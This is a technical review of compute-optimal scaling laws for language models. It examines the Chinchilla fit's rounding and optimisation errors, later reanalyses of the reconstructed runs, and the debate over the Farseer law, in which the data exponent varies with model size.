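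Rounding the exponents to two decimal places, as the paper prints them (0.34 and 0.28), shrinks the recommended model by a fifth. With the same A and B, the best model then has 32 billion parameters and is trained on 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter.

The unrounded formula also gives the loss for other ways of spending the same budget:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
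| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion | 2.98 trillion | 93 | 0.111 | 0.115 | 1.919 |
| 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 20 | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |

The predicted loss changes little near its minimum, varying by only about 0.003 nats between 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. A small error in the loss can therefore move the minimum a long way, which is how methods that describe the losses almost equally well can recommend quite different model sizes. If the formula is roughly right, choosing 70 billion parameters when the best number is 40 billion raises the loss very little, although the larger model takes more compute to run after training. At Gopher's size, however, the predicted loss is well above the minimum.

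### Chinchilla against Gopher

Like most large models of the time, Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their three estimates that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end, citing data and computational efficiency, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both figures are close to the estimates from Approaches 1 and 2. Under the additive law, the best model for the same compute would have been little more than half as large.

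In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a summary on DeepMind's website, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) discuss PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 768 billion tokens. For PaLM's compute budget, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. The unrounded additive law gives about 79 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens for the same budget.

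Gopher and Chinchilla had close compute budgets, but the figures depend on how the operations are counted. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues counted in more detail and got 6.3 × 10²³ for the Gopher budget instead of 5.76 × 10²³.

Chinchilla performed better on almost everything that the team measured:

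| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 31.5% | 24.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 MMLU subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, and it did worse on only four BIG-bench tasks. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about the language-modelling results, because Chinchilla's training data, four times the size of Gopher's, is more likely to include the test passages. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also needs about a quarter of Gopher's memory and computation to process a token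 when in use.

The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence of how much the new allocation helped, because other things also changed. Chinchilla used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser used for Gopher, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a separate test with 680 million parameters, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. The tokenizer and data mixture also differed slightly. Chinchilla went through the largest web portion of MassiveText 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, while the scaling runs stopped short of a full pass over their data.

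A rough calculation suggests that the other changes mattered. For the actual sizes and token counts, the additive law predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be 0.046 nats per token lower than Gopher's. On the part of the Pile drawn from general web pages, the measured loss fell from 0.691 to 0.667 bits per byte, or nearly 0.07 nats per token if a token covers about four bytes. This text differs from the training data, so the two figures should not match exactly, but improvements in the optimiser could account for part of the difference.

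The team also ran a smaller and better controlled comparison at 10²¹ operations. The optimal model size for this budget was 2.86 billion parameters according to Approach 1 and 4.68 billion according to OpenAI's earlier advice. The team trained models with 2.80 billion and 4.74 billion parameters, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and depth-to-width ratio. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The additive law predicts a difference of about 0.015 nats.

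Neither experiment tests additivity, because each compares only two models, and the larger one was trained on less data in both cases. Hoffmann and colleagues list the small number of large runs as a limitation. They had only Gopher and Chinchilla at that scale, with no intermediate runs, and trained Chinchilla just once.

### Warning signs in the original paper

The paper reports that the formula's errors were larger for runs with at most 10²¹ operations than for those with more. The Huber loss gives little weight to large errors, so the fit in effect treated many of the small runs as outliers and followed the large ones. When the team raised δ, which gives large errors more influence, the formula matched the small runs better but predicted held-out larger runs poorly. The choice of δ should have mattered less if one set of coefficients were right for the whole range. But noisier or less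 well-tuned small runs could also produce this pattern, as could the fault in the fitting routine.

The best model size, N_opt, also departed from a power law in compute, C. On logarithmic axes, the measured points bent downwards at high compute instead of following a straight line. When the team divided the points from Approach 1 into three groups by compute and fitted a line to each, the lines gave different projections. The team warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large budgets.

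This curvature is a problem for the additive law, which makes N_opt an exact power of C for any choice of coefficients. It doesn't show that N and D interact, however, because the law with an outer exponent, which does make them interact, has the same closed form for N_opt and can't produce the curvature either. If the curvature is real and not a result of uneven tuning, at least one of the two terms must differ from a simple power law, or N and D must interact in some other way.

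The clearest warning was the disagreement between the additive law and the other two methods. The paper gives the number of tokens for which a model of each size would be compute-optimal:

| Parameters | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 (additive law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
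| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

At 1 billion parameters, within the range of the experiments, the additive law's optimal token count is about a third higher than the other methods'. For a model of nearly Chinchilla's size, it is 4.1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.7 trillion under Approach 2, and at 1 trillion parameters the ratio is more than three to one. The small difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.49 compounds with every tenfold increase in compute.

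Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of predictions as similar and attributed the smaller model sizes from Approach 3 to curvature in the relation between compute and optimal model size. The fit gave more weight to high-compute runs, where the curve was less steep, so it projected smaller models at large budgets. This explanation was reasonable, and it would have meant that the formula captured a real trend that the other methods had averaged out. Besiroglu and colleagues instead traced the disagreement to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. The Chinchilla paper's practical advice did not depend on the faulty coefficients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the advice holds under perturbations of the original analysis.

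## Reanalyses of the Chinchilla runs

Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula without the losses behind it. This omission is common. Only 17 of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed came with scores or model checkpoints. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had to recover the runs from a figure to check the additive fit. Several later studies reuse their reconstruction, so its precision limits what anyone outside DeepMind can learn from these runs.

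### Recovering the runs from a figure

The figure shows each training run as a coloured dot, with compute C on the horizontal axis, the number of parameters N on the vertical axis, and the final loss as the colour. The Epoch team converted the PDF to a format that stores every dot's position and colour as text, then read off the values with a program. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. The number of training tokens D follows from D = C/(6N).

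The recovered losses are less precise than the originals. The colour scale has 256 shades, spaced logarithmically between losses of 2 and 5, so neighbouring shades represent losses about 0.36% apart, or 0.009 nats at a loss of 2.5. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, which makes the model sizes slightly uncertain too.

Five runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. All five were large models trained with about 10¹⁹ operations and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The team could not explain the high losses and excluded these runs from the main fit, which used 240 runs.

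### An optimiser that stopped too early

With the same formula, the same Huber threshold and the same number of starting points as the original, the refit gave

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The significant changes are the rises in E, from 1.69 to 1.82, and in β, from 0.285 to 0.366. B is five times its old value, but its standard error is 1,293, and a larger β requires a larger B to fit the same losses.

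Within the range of the runs, the published and new laws nearly agree. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, they predict losses of 2.531 (with E unrounded) and 2.530. Their predictions for Chinchilla itself are further apart, at 1.921 and 1.974. They also divide the loss differently, with a data term of 0.142 under the published law and 0.075 under the new one, so the published law makes the remaining benefit from more data look about twice as large. Besiroglu and colleagues list later work that relied on the published numbers, including a study of how to trade compute used in training against compute used to run the model, a popular essay on the supply of training text, and some of Epoch AI's own research.

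The refit also removes the disagreement between the additive law and the other two methods, so curvature isn't needed to explain it. The best model size now grows as C^0.513. At Gopher's budget, the new coefficients give an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to what the DeepMind team trained.

Rounding the exponents was one of two separate faults in the published fit. Besiroglu and colleagues compared fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood was 562 with the rounded coefficients, 838 with the unrounded ones, and 880 with the refit. Most of the visible misfit therefore came from rounding. The remaining 42-point gap between the unrounded coefficients and the refit is still far more than chance would produce, and it accounts for the difference between 59 and 18 tokens per parameter at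 Gopher's budget.

The second fault explains those 42 points. According to the replication paper, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla study, confirmed that the team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Both versions have the same minimum, but an optimiser stops when the slope, or its progress per step, falls below a fixed tolerance. With a Huber threshold of 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the summed loss. Averaging made the objective so small that the optimiser stopped well before the minimum. The Epoch researchers have since said that making the same mistake on the reconstructed runs reproduces the published law, which is also good evidence that the reconstruction is sound.

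The same fault produced the very narrow interval for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455. The DeepMind team's refits to random samples of its runs also stopped early, so the coefficients barely moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their optimiser to convergence and got an interval about 50 times as wide. Because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. When extrapolated to budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

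### Ambiguous parameter counts and awkward runs

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* raised a different concern, about the parameter counts, N. The Chinchilla paper lists the parameter count and dimensions, such as width and number of layers, of each of its 50 models. Applying the standard transformer formula to those dimensions gives a lower count for every model, with an average gap of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. A formula with five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts.

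The ambiguity hardly matters, because with any of the three sets of parameter counts, the five coefficients stay within their errors and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. For example, if every count were 7.4% too high, A would rise by about 2.5% to compensate, well within its 26% standard error in the refit, and the other four coefficients would not change.

The study then deliberately altered the models' parameter counts and refit the law. Adding the same number to every count mattered because it changed the small models' counts most in relative terms. As that number went from −40 million to +40 million (the smallest model has about 42 million parameters), the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters began to vary with compute. Leaving out the embeddings, as OpenAI did, causes a similar error. Stretching or compressing the whole range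 of sizes also changed the trend, while random errors mainly widened the uncertainty. All these refits assumed the additive law, so they test how stable its coefficients are, not whether N and D interact.

The choice of runs affects the fit more than the parameter counts do. Czech and colleagues fitted the additive law by least squares to 217 of the recovered runs, each using less than 10²¹ operations. The table compares their fit with the published law and the Epoch team's two refits. The last two columns are calculated from each fit's coefficients.

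| Fit of the additive law | E | α | β | Exponent of best N | Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 59 |
| 240 runs, without the five odd ones | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 18 |
| All 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 6 |
| 217 runs below 10²¹ operations | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 6 |

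(For all 245 runs, the replication paper reports an exponent of 0.512 and 25.6 tokens per parameter. The coefficients it prints for that fit don't give those values, so one or the other is probably a misprint.)

Czech and colleagues also tried two other ways of penalising errors on the 217 runs, and the recommended ratio stayed between 6 and 8 tokens per parameter. The difference therefore seems to come more from the selection of runs than from the penalty. It has little practical effect. According to the 240-run fit, training at 6 or 59 tokens per parameter with Gopher's compute budget would raise the loss only about 0.003 nats above its minimum.

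Five of the 245 runs move β from 0.366 to 0.452, a shift of more than four times its standard error in the main fit. That shouldn't happen if the formula describes all the runs. The five models were trained on far too little data for their size, and their losses are higher than the law predicts, as they would be if the law were missing an interaction between model size and data. But Barkeshli and colleagues attribute the high losses to poor optimisation, and five runs are too few to settle which explanation is right.

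### Parabolas through a lopsided valley

Czech and colleagues traced the small error of Approach 2 to the lopsided shape of the valley that its parabolas approximate. A short expansion shows how it arises. Let w be the distance from the true optimum in log N. At fixed compute, the additive law becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size and data terms at the optimum. The minimum requires αP = βQ. Expanding in powers of w and using this condition gives

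L = constant + ½αP(α + β)·[w² + ((β − α)/3)·w³ + …]

The cubic term makes the loss curve steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. This term is zero when α = β and grows with distance from the minimum. A parabola has no cubic term, so fitting one to the curve shifts the estimated minimum away from the true one.

The shift is small for Chinchilla's published exponents. The error in the coefficient of the resulting power law is 0.3% when model sizes range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% when they range from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. On a more lopsided surface, with exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, using the widest range underestimates the best number of tokens by 23%.

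Runs that are not centred on the optimum cause a worse problem. Experimenters have to guess the optimum before training, and their guesses may get worse as budgets grow. In one simulation, the range of token counts was centred on the optimum at the smallest budget but on three times the optimum at the largest. This made the fitted exponent wrong too, so the error grew with extrapolation. On the lopsided surface, the combined errors reached 35% at 10²⁴ operations.

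Czech and colleagues estimate the share of compute that a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best allocation. For the published Llama 3 runs, extrapolated to the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the share is 6.5%, or about $1.4 million. For the recovered Chinchilla runs, extrapolated to about Gopher's budget, it is 37.9%, and it falls to 12.5% once they remove runs and budgets poorly suited to the method. These percentages depend on taking a direct fit of the additive law as correct. Direct fits to the Chinchilla runs disagree with one another, so the 37.9% is better read as a disagreement between two methods than as a measurement of wasted compute.

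Their remedy is a safer way to do the direct fit, called variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly. The computer only has to search over pairs of exponents, solving for the other coefficients at each pair and keeping the pair with the smallest error. This helps because the full five-coefficient problem is badly conditioned. Its error changes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one, so an optimiser can satisfy its stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values. For the two exponents alone, the ratio is about 11.

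In simulations with noise and drifting centres, the worst error in the exponent of N was 716% for parabola fits, 44% for a careful fit in the style of the Chinchilla paper, and 34% for variable projection. The last two had about the same typical accuracy, so the main advantage of variable projection is that it protects against an occasional very bad fit. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centred runs, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance. But all the simulated losses came from an additive law. Variable projection also depends on that law, because A and B no longer enter linearly once an outer exponent is applied to their terms.

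### Flexible curves and separate exponents

Barkeshli and colleagues modeled the 240 recovered runs without assuming a formula for the loss, using a small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from the losses of runs with similar N and D. They fitted each method to a random 80% of the runs, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 20 such splits. The additive law's mean squared error on the unseen runs was almost twice that of either flexible method.

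The flexible methods were tested on unseen runs, so their better fit can't come just from memorising noise. The team recommends replacing the formula with regression of this kind. That seems too strong, at least for forecasting, because random splits test interpolation. The team also had to trim the ends of the compute range by hand in almost every case, partly because the fits became unreliable near the edge of the data. The better fit doesn't change the division of compute much either. The neural network implies that the best N grows as C^0.482, compared with C^0.513 for the additive law.

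The result doesn't show what is wrong with the formula, because an additive law with curves other than power laws might have done as well as the neural network.

A second analysis in the same paper bears more directly on additivity. For each model size, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve,

L = E_N + B_N/D^β_N

Under the additive law, E_N changes with model size because it includes the size term, but B_N and β_N are the same for every model. The fitted values of β_N, however, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Without two extreme values, their mean was 0.41 and their standard deviation 0.085. If this variation is real, ten times as much data would halve the data term for a model with an exponent of 0.3 and cut it to a quarter for one with an exponent of 0.6.

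Much of the spread is probably noise. The exponent fitted to all 240 runs has a standard error of about 0.02. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an exponent fitted to only 12 runs would have a standard error of about 0.09. That is as large as the observed spread, even if every model had the same true exponent. Most sizes probably have fewer than 12 runs, since 240 runs over the paper's 50 sizes average about five each. Each curve also has its own floor, E_N, and a higher floor with a steeper curve can look much like a lower floor with a shallower one over a short range of D. Barkeshli and colleagues themselves found that the coefficients depended noticeably on which range of data they fitted.

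If the exponent really depends on model size, it should also rise or fall steadily from small models to large. The paper describes considerable variation but no such trend. Its new experiments with small transformers gave mixed results. In one set of two-layer models, the exponents for different sizes had a standard deviation of 0.022. In two other sets, which used a different scheme for scaling the learning rate and initial weights with model width, the standard deviation was about 0.09.

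The separate curves fit much more closely, with a mean squared error of 7.76 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 4.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the additive law (root-mean-square errors of about 0.009 and 0.022 nats). But, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge, the separate curves have many more coefficients. A curve with three coefficients fitted to five points will pass close to them whatever the true relationship is. If there were five runs per size, the usual correction for the number of coefficients would shrink the gap in mean squared error from a factor of six to about two and a half, not far from the factor of two on unseen runs.

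The moderate misfit that remains, an error of 0.022, is too large to come from rounding to the nearest shade, which moves a loss of 2.5 by less than 0.005 nats. Misread model sizes, uneven tuning and random variation between training runs could add to the error, but they would also have made the flexible methods less accurate. The formula is therefore probably wrong in detail even within the range of the Chinchilla runs. The evidence that β itself changes with N is much weaker.

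### What runs at a fixed ratio leave undetermined

The Chinchilla runs at least vary N and D separately. When every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, k, D = kN. If α and β are also equal, the additive law becomes

L = E + (A + B·k^−α)/N^α

The loss depends only on the sum in the brackets, so any pair of A and B that gives the same sum fits the runs equally well, no matter how many models one trains.

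Suppose that k = 20 and both exponents are 0.35. The pair A = 400 and B = 1,000 then gives the same loss as A = 600 and B = 429 for every model on the line. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the reducible loss (the part above E) is 0.531 nats under both pairs. With 200 billion tokens, it is 0.394 under the first pair and 0.472 under the second. The compute-optimal ratio differs even more, at about 14 tokens per parameter under the first pair and about 0.4 under the second.

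An interaction term such as F/(ND)^(α/2) disappears in the same way. When D = kN, it becomes F·k^(−α/2)/N^α and joins the sum in the brackets. The outer exponent that Videau and colleagues add to the law also disappears, because a power of a power law in N is another power law in N.

α and β are not exactly equal, but the difference does little to help separate A from B. Along the line, the ratio of the size term to the data term changes as N^(β−α). With the published exponents, a fifteenfold range of model sizes changes that ratio by only about 16%, which the experimenter has to detect through noise. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proves that the conditioning of this problem worsens with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap makes it four times worse.

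In that paper, researchers at Syracuse University and Amazon trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections to see how much this matters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens. The researchers fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design and tested the predictions on the same unseen runs, which had larger models or more data than those used for fitting.

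The fixed-ratio design fitted its own runs better, explaining 98.5% of the variation in loss against 95.3% for the crossed design. On unseen runs the order reversed, with 83.7% against 93.2%. The crossed design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. For one collection, Wikipedia, the additive law implied that the best N grows as C^0.36 when fitted to one design and as C^0.68 when fitted to the other. (The second fit put E at zero, the lowest value allowed, so it isn't a good guide to the true exponent.)

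The 97.3% overstates the evidence because the 1,500 comparisons aren't independent experiments. They reuse the same training runs with different random starts for the fitting routine. A smaller trial at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter favoured the crossed design in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. The team also drew subsets of equal size from ten public collections of training runs, and the crossed subsets did better in half of the comparisons. The algebra for a single ratio is secure, but it isn't yet known how much a developer loses by using several nearby ratios at larger scales.

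The team's remedy is to use token-to-parameter ratios that are far apart. By its rule of thumb, 20 runs divided between ratios of 20 and 400 are enough to separate A from B, but 20 runs divided between 20 and 100 are not, although the second design passes a more exact calculation for the team's own model sizes. Of the 24 published designs the team could check, 11 passed. The Chinchilla design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so a lack of variety in the runs does not explain the faulty coefficients of 2022.

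### Faults in the coefficients and faults in the formula

The rounded coefficients, the optimizer's early stop and the overly narrow confidence intervals were estimation errors. Correcting them did not require changing the formula, and the corrected law agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that the DeepMind team used. The bias in the parabola fits is not caused by a failure of additivity either, since it appears even when the additive law is exactly true. Training models at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters is a flaw in experimental design that leaves both the coefficients and the formula in doubt.

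The higher error on unseen runs and the influence of the five outliers both count against the formula, but neither shows that it lacks an interaction between N and D. The kernel regression could be used to check. Barkeshli and colleagues built it from three equally weighted parts, one that depends on N, one that depends on D, and one that depends on both. Refitting it without the third part would produce a flexible additive law, and if the error on unseen runs rose clearly, the cause would have to be an interaction. With 240 losses read from colours, the result might still be uncertain. A grid with many amounts of data at each model size, and losses recorded directly, would give a much clearer test.

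## The Farseer grid: a data exponent that changes with model size

In 2025, researchers at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, released a grid of this kind. They had trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) concluded that the gain from more data depends on model size, and proposed a law called Farseer, in which the exponent of the data term changes with N. Two later studies of the same runs reached different conclusions about how well this law extrapolates.

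### The training runs

The paper's main grid has 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters without embeddings. The team trained each size on 11 to 18 amounts of data, between 1 billion and 512 billion tokens, with each amount √2 times the one before. The paper gives √2 as the spacing for model sizes too, but the listed sizes are only about 1.19 times apart. Neighbouring models use token budgets offset by half a step, so the runs form two interleaved grids, each spaced by √2 in both directions. The runs range from about 0.3 to 1,800 tokens per parameter, which easily avoids the problem of a fixed ratio. The public file contains 404 runs, some with models as small as 100 million parameters. Videau and colleagues estimated the mixed derivative from these runs.

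The team set each run's learning rate and batch size using formulas in N and D from its earlier work. It aimed for settings that were good enough, not strictly optimal, and kept the models' proportions constant across sizes. Uneven tuning is therefore less of a concern than in older grids, but it could still explain part of an apparent interaction between N and D. For example, every run had a 2,000-step warmup, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

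StepFun measured the loss in bits per character, on 30 million tokens of web pages, books and academic papers that were not in the training data. This loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, divided by the number of characters. For a fixed text and tokenizer, it is a constant multiple of the loss per token, so changing units cannot create or remove an interaction.

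### Subtracting neighbouring runs

To look for an interaction, the team compared runs of the same model that were one step of data apart:

R(N, D) = L(N, D) − L(N, √2·D)

Subtracting the two losses cancels the irreducible loss and every term that depends only on N. Under an additive law, L = E + f(N) + g(D), this leaves g(D) − g(√2·D), which at a given D is the same for every model size. This is the interaction test described earlier, applied across a whole grid.

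The remainder varied with model size. At a fixed amount of data, a power law in N explained 75% of the variation in R on logarithmic scales. If the additive law were right, R would not depend on N, and this figure would be close to zero. The team also ran the reverse test, subtracting the loss of a larger model from that of a smaller one trained on the same data. A power law in D explained 85% of the variation in this difference.

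The same subtraction gives the shape of the data term. For each model, R fell along an almost straight line on logarithmic axes as D grew, and a power law explained 98% of the variation. This is what a data term of the form B/D^p would produce, because subtracting B/(√2·D)^p from B/D^p leaves

B·(1 − 2^(−p/2)) / D^p

which has the same exponent. The slope of the line therefore gives p, and its height gives B, without any need to estimate the loss that the model would reach with unlimited data. The separate curves that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs did need that estimate, and their exponents showed no clear trend, whereas StepFun's changed smoothly from small models to large.

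Subtraction makes noise a bigger problem, though, because the differences are small. At around 200 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts that one more step of data lowers the loss of the 201-million-parameter model by about 0.002 bits per character. The law's residual errors for the smallest models are about the same size.

### The law and its staged fit

The Farseer law lets both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term depend on N:

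L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) · D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

Here α, β and γ are new constants, unrelated to the exponents of the additive law. The first term is the loss a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. It combines the irreducible loss with the penalty for finite model size. The second exponential is the coefficient of the data term, B(N), and the third is its exponent, p(N). If a₁ and a₂ were both zero, B and p would be the same for every model size and the law would be additive.

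The team fitted the nine constants in three stages:

1. For each model size, it fitted a straight line to log R against log D and read off one value of p and one of B.
2. It looked for simple curves through these values as functions of N. It tried several combinations of logarithms and powers, chose the exponential of a power of N for both, and then adjusted α and β in turn to reduce the error over all the differences.
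3. It subtracted the fitted data term from every measured loss and averaged the remainders for each model size. It then fitted the first term of the law to those averages, with a relative error of 0.09%.

The curves chosen for p and B in the second stage did not fit much better than plain power laws for both, with an error of 0.113 on the team's scale compared with 0.132. For the first term, the chosen curve fit much better, with about one-eighth the error of a power law.

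The fitted law is

L = exp(−0.021·N^0.169 − 0.091) + exp(88.01·N^−0.1 − 6.287) · D^(−exp(−0.124·N^0.123 + 0.424))

The table shows what it implies for three model sizes. The published constants are rounded, so the figures are approximate.

| Parameters | Exponent p(N) | Data term at 5 billion tokens | Data term at 50 billion tokens | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201 million | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
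| 1 billion | 0.31 | 0.112 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.21 | 0.176 | 0.109 | 0.067 |

(Savings are differences of the unrounded terms, in bits per character.)

The exponent halves between the smallest model and the largest, so ten times the data removes 62% of the smallest model's data term but only 38% of the largest model's. The largest model's loss still falls further, because its data term is much larger to begin with. The interaction between model size and data is weaker in short runs. According to the formula, going from 2 billion to 4 billion tokens lowers the loss by between 0.028 and 0.029 for all three models.

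The law cannot hold at every scale. As N grows without limit, p(N) falls to zero, B(N) approaches exp(−6.287) and the first term vanishes, so the predicted loss approaches about 0.002 bits per character regardless of the amount of data. This implies that a large enough model trained on only a billion tokens would predict text almost perfectly, which is impossible. The formula describes the measured range and perhaps some distance beyond it, but its constants do not give a reliable estimate of the irreducible loss.

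### Why the additive law errs at both ends

An additive law predicts the same reduction in loss from the same increase in data at every model size, because its size term can move a model's whole curve up or down but cannot tilt it. If the law's predicted reduction between 5 billion and 50 billion tokens is 0.057, the value for the 1-billion-parameter model in the table, it is too large by 0.009 for the smallest model and too small by 0.010 for the largest.

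The best fit of the additive law spreads the error. For the smallest model, it predicts a loss about 0.005 too high at 5 billion tokens and 0.005 too low at 50 billion. For the largest model, the signs are reversed. These errors are around 1% of the loss, and they grow for models further from the middle of the size range or for a wider range of data. StepFun found this pattern in its own fits, where the additive law was most accurate near the middle of the range of N and less accurate towards both ends.

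The additive law tends to overestimate the loss when extrapolated to larger models and more data, because it underestimates how much large models gain from training on more data.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) still fits the additive law to this grid, using 324 of the 404 runs, with exponents of 0.30 for model size and 0.349 for data. It drops the 80 runs with the highest losses, on the grounds that they are undertrained and the power laws do not yet apply to them. This is reasonable for studying well-trained models, but it removes one of the corners of the grid where an interaction between model size and data, which the additive law omits, would be easiest to see.

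### StepFun's extrapolation test

The team tested its law on runs left out of the fit. Some were larger or longer than any fitted run, and others fell between the grid points. The largest model had 25.1 billion parameters, and the law's prediction for it was off by 0.47%. Over all the test runs, the average error was 0.50% for the Farseer law and 2.68% for the additive law.

The paper's abstract describes this as "reducing extrapolation error by 433%", but an error can't fall by more than 100%. The 433% is how much larger the additive law's error is than the Farseer law's. The reduction from 2.68% to 0.50% is about 81%.

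The paper also says that the 25.1-billion-parameter model lies more than an order of magnitude beyond the fitted scale, but it is about four times as large as the largest fitted model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) puts the compute of the large held-out runs at 1.7 to 5.4 times the top of the fitted range. This is a useful test, but the extrapolation is short compared with Chinchilla's, where Gopher's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest budget in Approach 2.

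The error was similar, at 0.60%, when StepFun fitted the law only to models with at most 1.9 billion parameters and extrapolated to 6.4 billion, a slightly smaller relative increase in size. Including models up to 5.4 billion in the fit reduced the error to 0.06%. StepFun also trained models of nine sizes on a mixture of English and Chinese text. When fitted to the smaller ones, the law predicted the loss of the largest, with 3.2 billion parameters, to within 0.08%.

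Farseer's accuracy depends heavily on whether N includes the embedding parameters. All the results above exclude them. Refitting the law with embeddings included more than quadrupled the error at 25.1 billion parameters, to 0.029. If that is a relative error, as elsewhere in the paper, it is 2.9%, slightly worse than the additive law's average, and the change in counting would erase Farseer's whole advantage.

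### The dispute over accuracy

Videau and colleagues at Meta refitted both laws to the Farseer runs with the same optimiser, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the formulas. They tested the fits on seven large held-out runs, with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters and 126 to 453 billion tokens. The average error was 2.43% for the Farseer law and 2.46% for the additive law, which would mean that the Farseer law's extra constants gave no real improvement in accuracy.

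Bryant and Liu, of the company Arena Physica, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted each law to the 404 runs (400 after averaging duplicates) and predicted the seven large ones. The Farseer law was far more accurate than the additive law, whose predictions were too high, and about as accurate as their own formula. They also held out about a tenth of the ordinary grid, first the runs with the most compute and then those with the most data. The table includes these tests and one by the Meta team, which held out the runs that used the most compute at each of 14 token-to-parameter ratios.

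| Test on the Farseer runs | Additive law | Farseer law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues at StepFun, held-out runs | 2.68% | 0.50% |
| Videau and colleagues, seven large runs | 2.46% | 2.43% |
| Videau and colleagues, 112 most expensive runs | 2.34% | 0.80% |
| Bryant and Liu, runs with the most compute | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Bryant and Liu, runs with the most data | 1.5% | 0.7% |

(The last two rows are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, which are close to percentage errors at this size. The other rows are mean absolute percentage errors.)

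Only one of the five tests shows no advantage for the Farseer law, and the fit behind it is suspect. Inside the fitted range, Meta's version of the Farseer law had an error of 1.73% on held-out runs, compared with 0.77% for the additive law. The Farseer law should not do so much worse there, because it can make its data term the same for every model and also has a flexible size term. Overfitting is unlikely with nine constants and about 300 runs. When Bryant and Liu cross-validated their own fits, the error was about 0.3% for the Farseer law and 0.9% for the additive law. A much better set of constants therefore exists, at least for the losses they used, and Meta's optimiser probably failed to find it.

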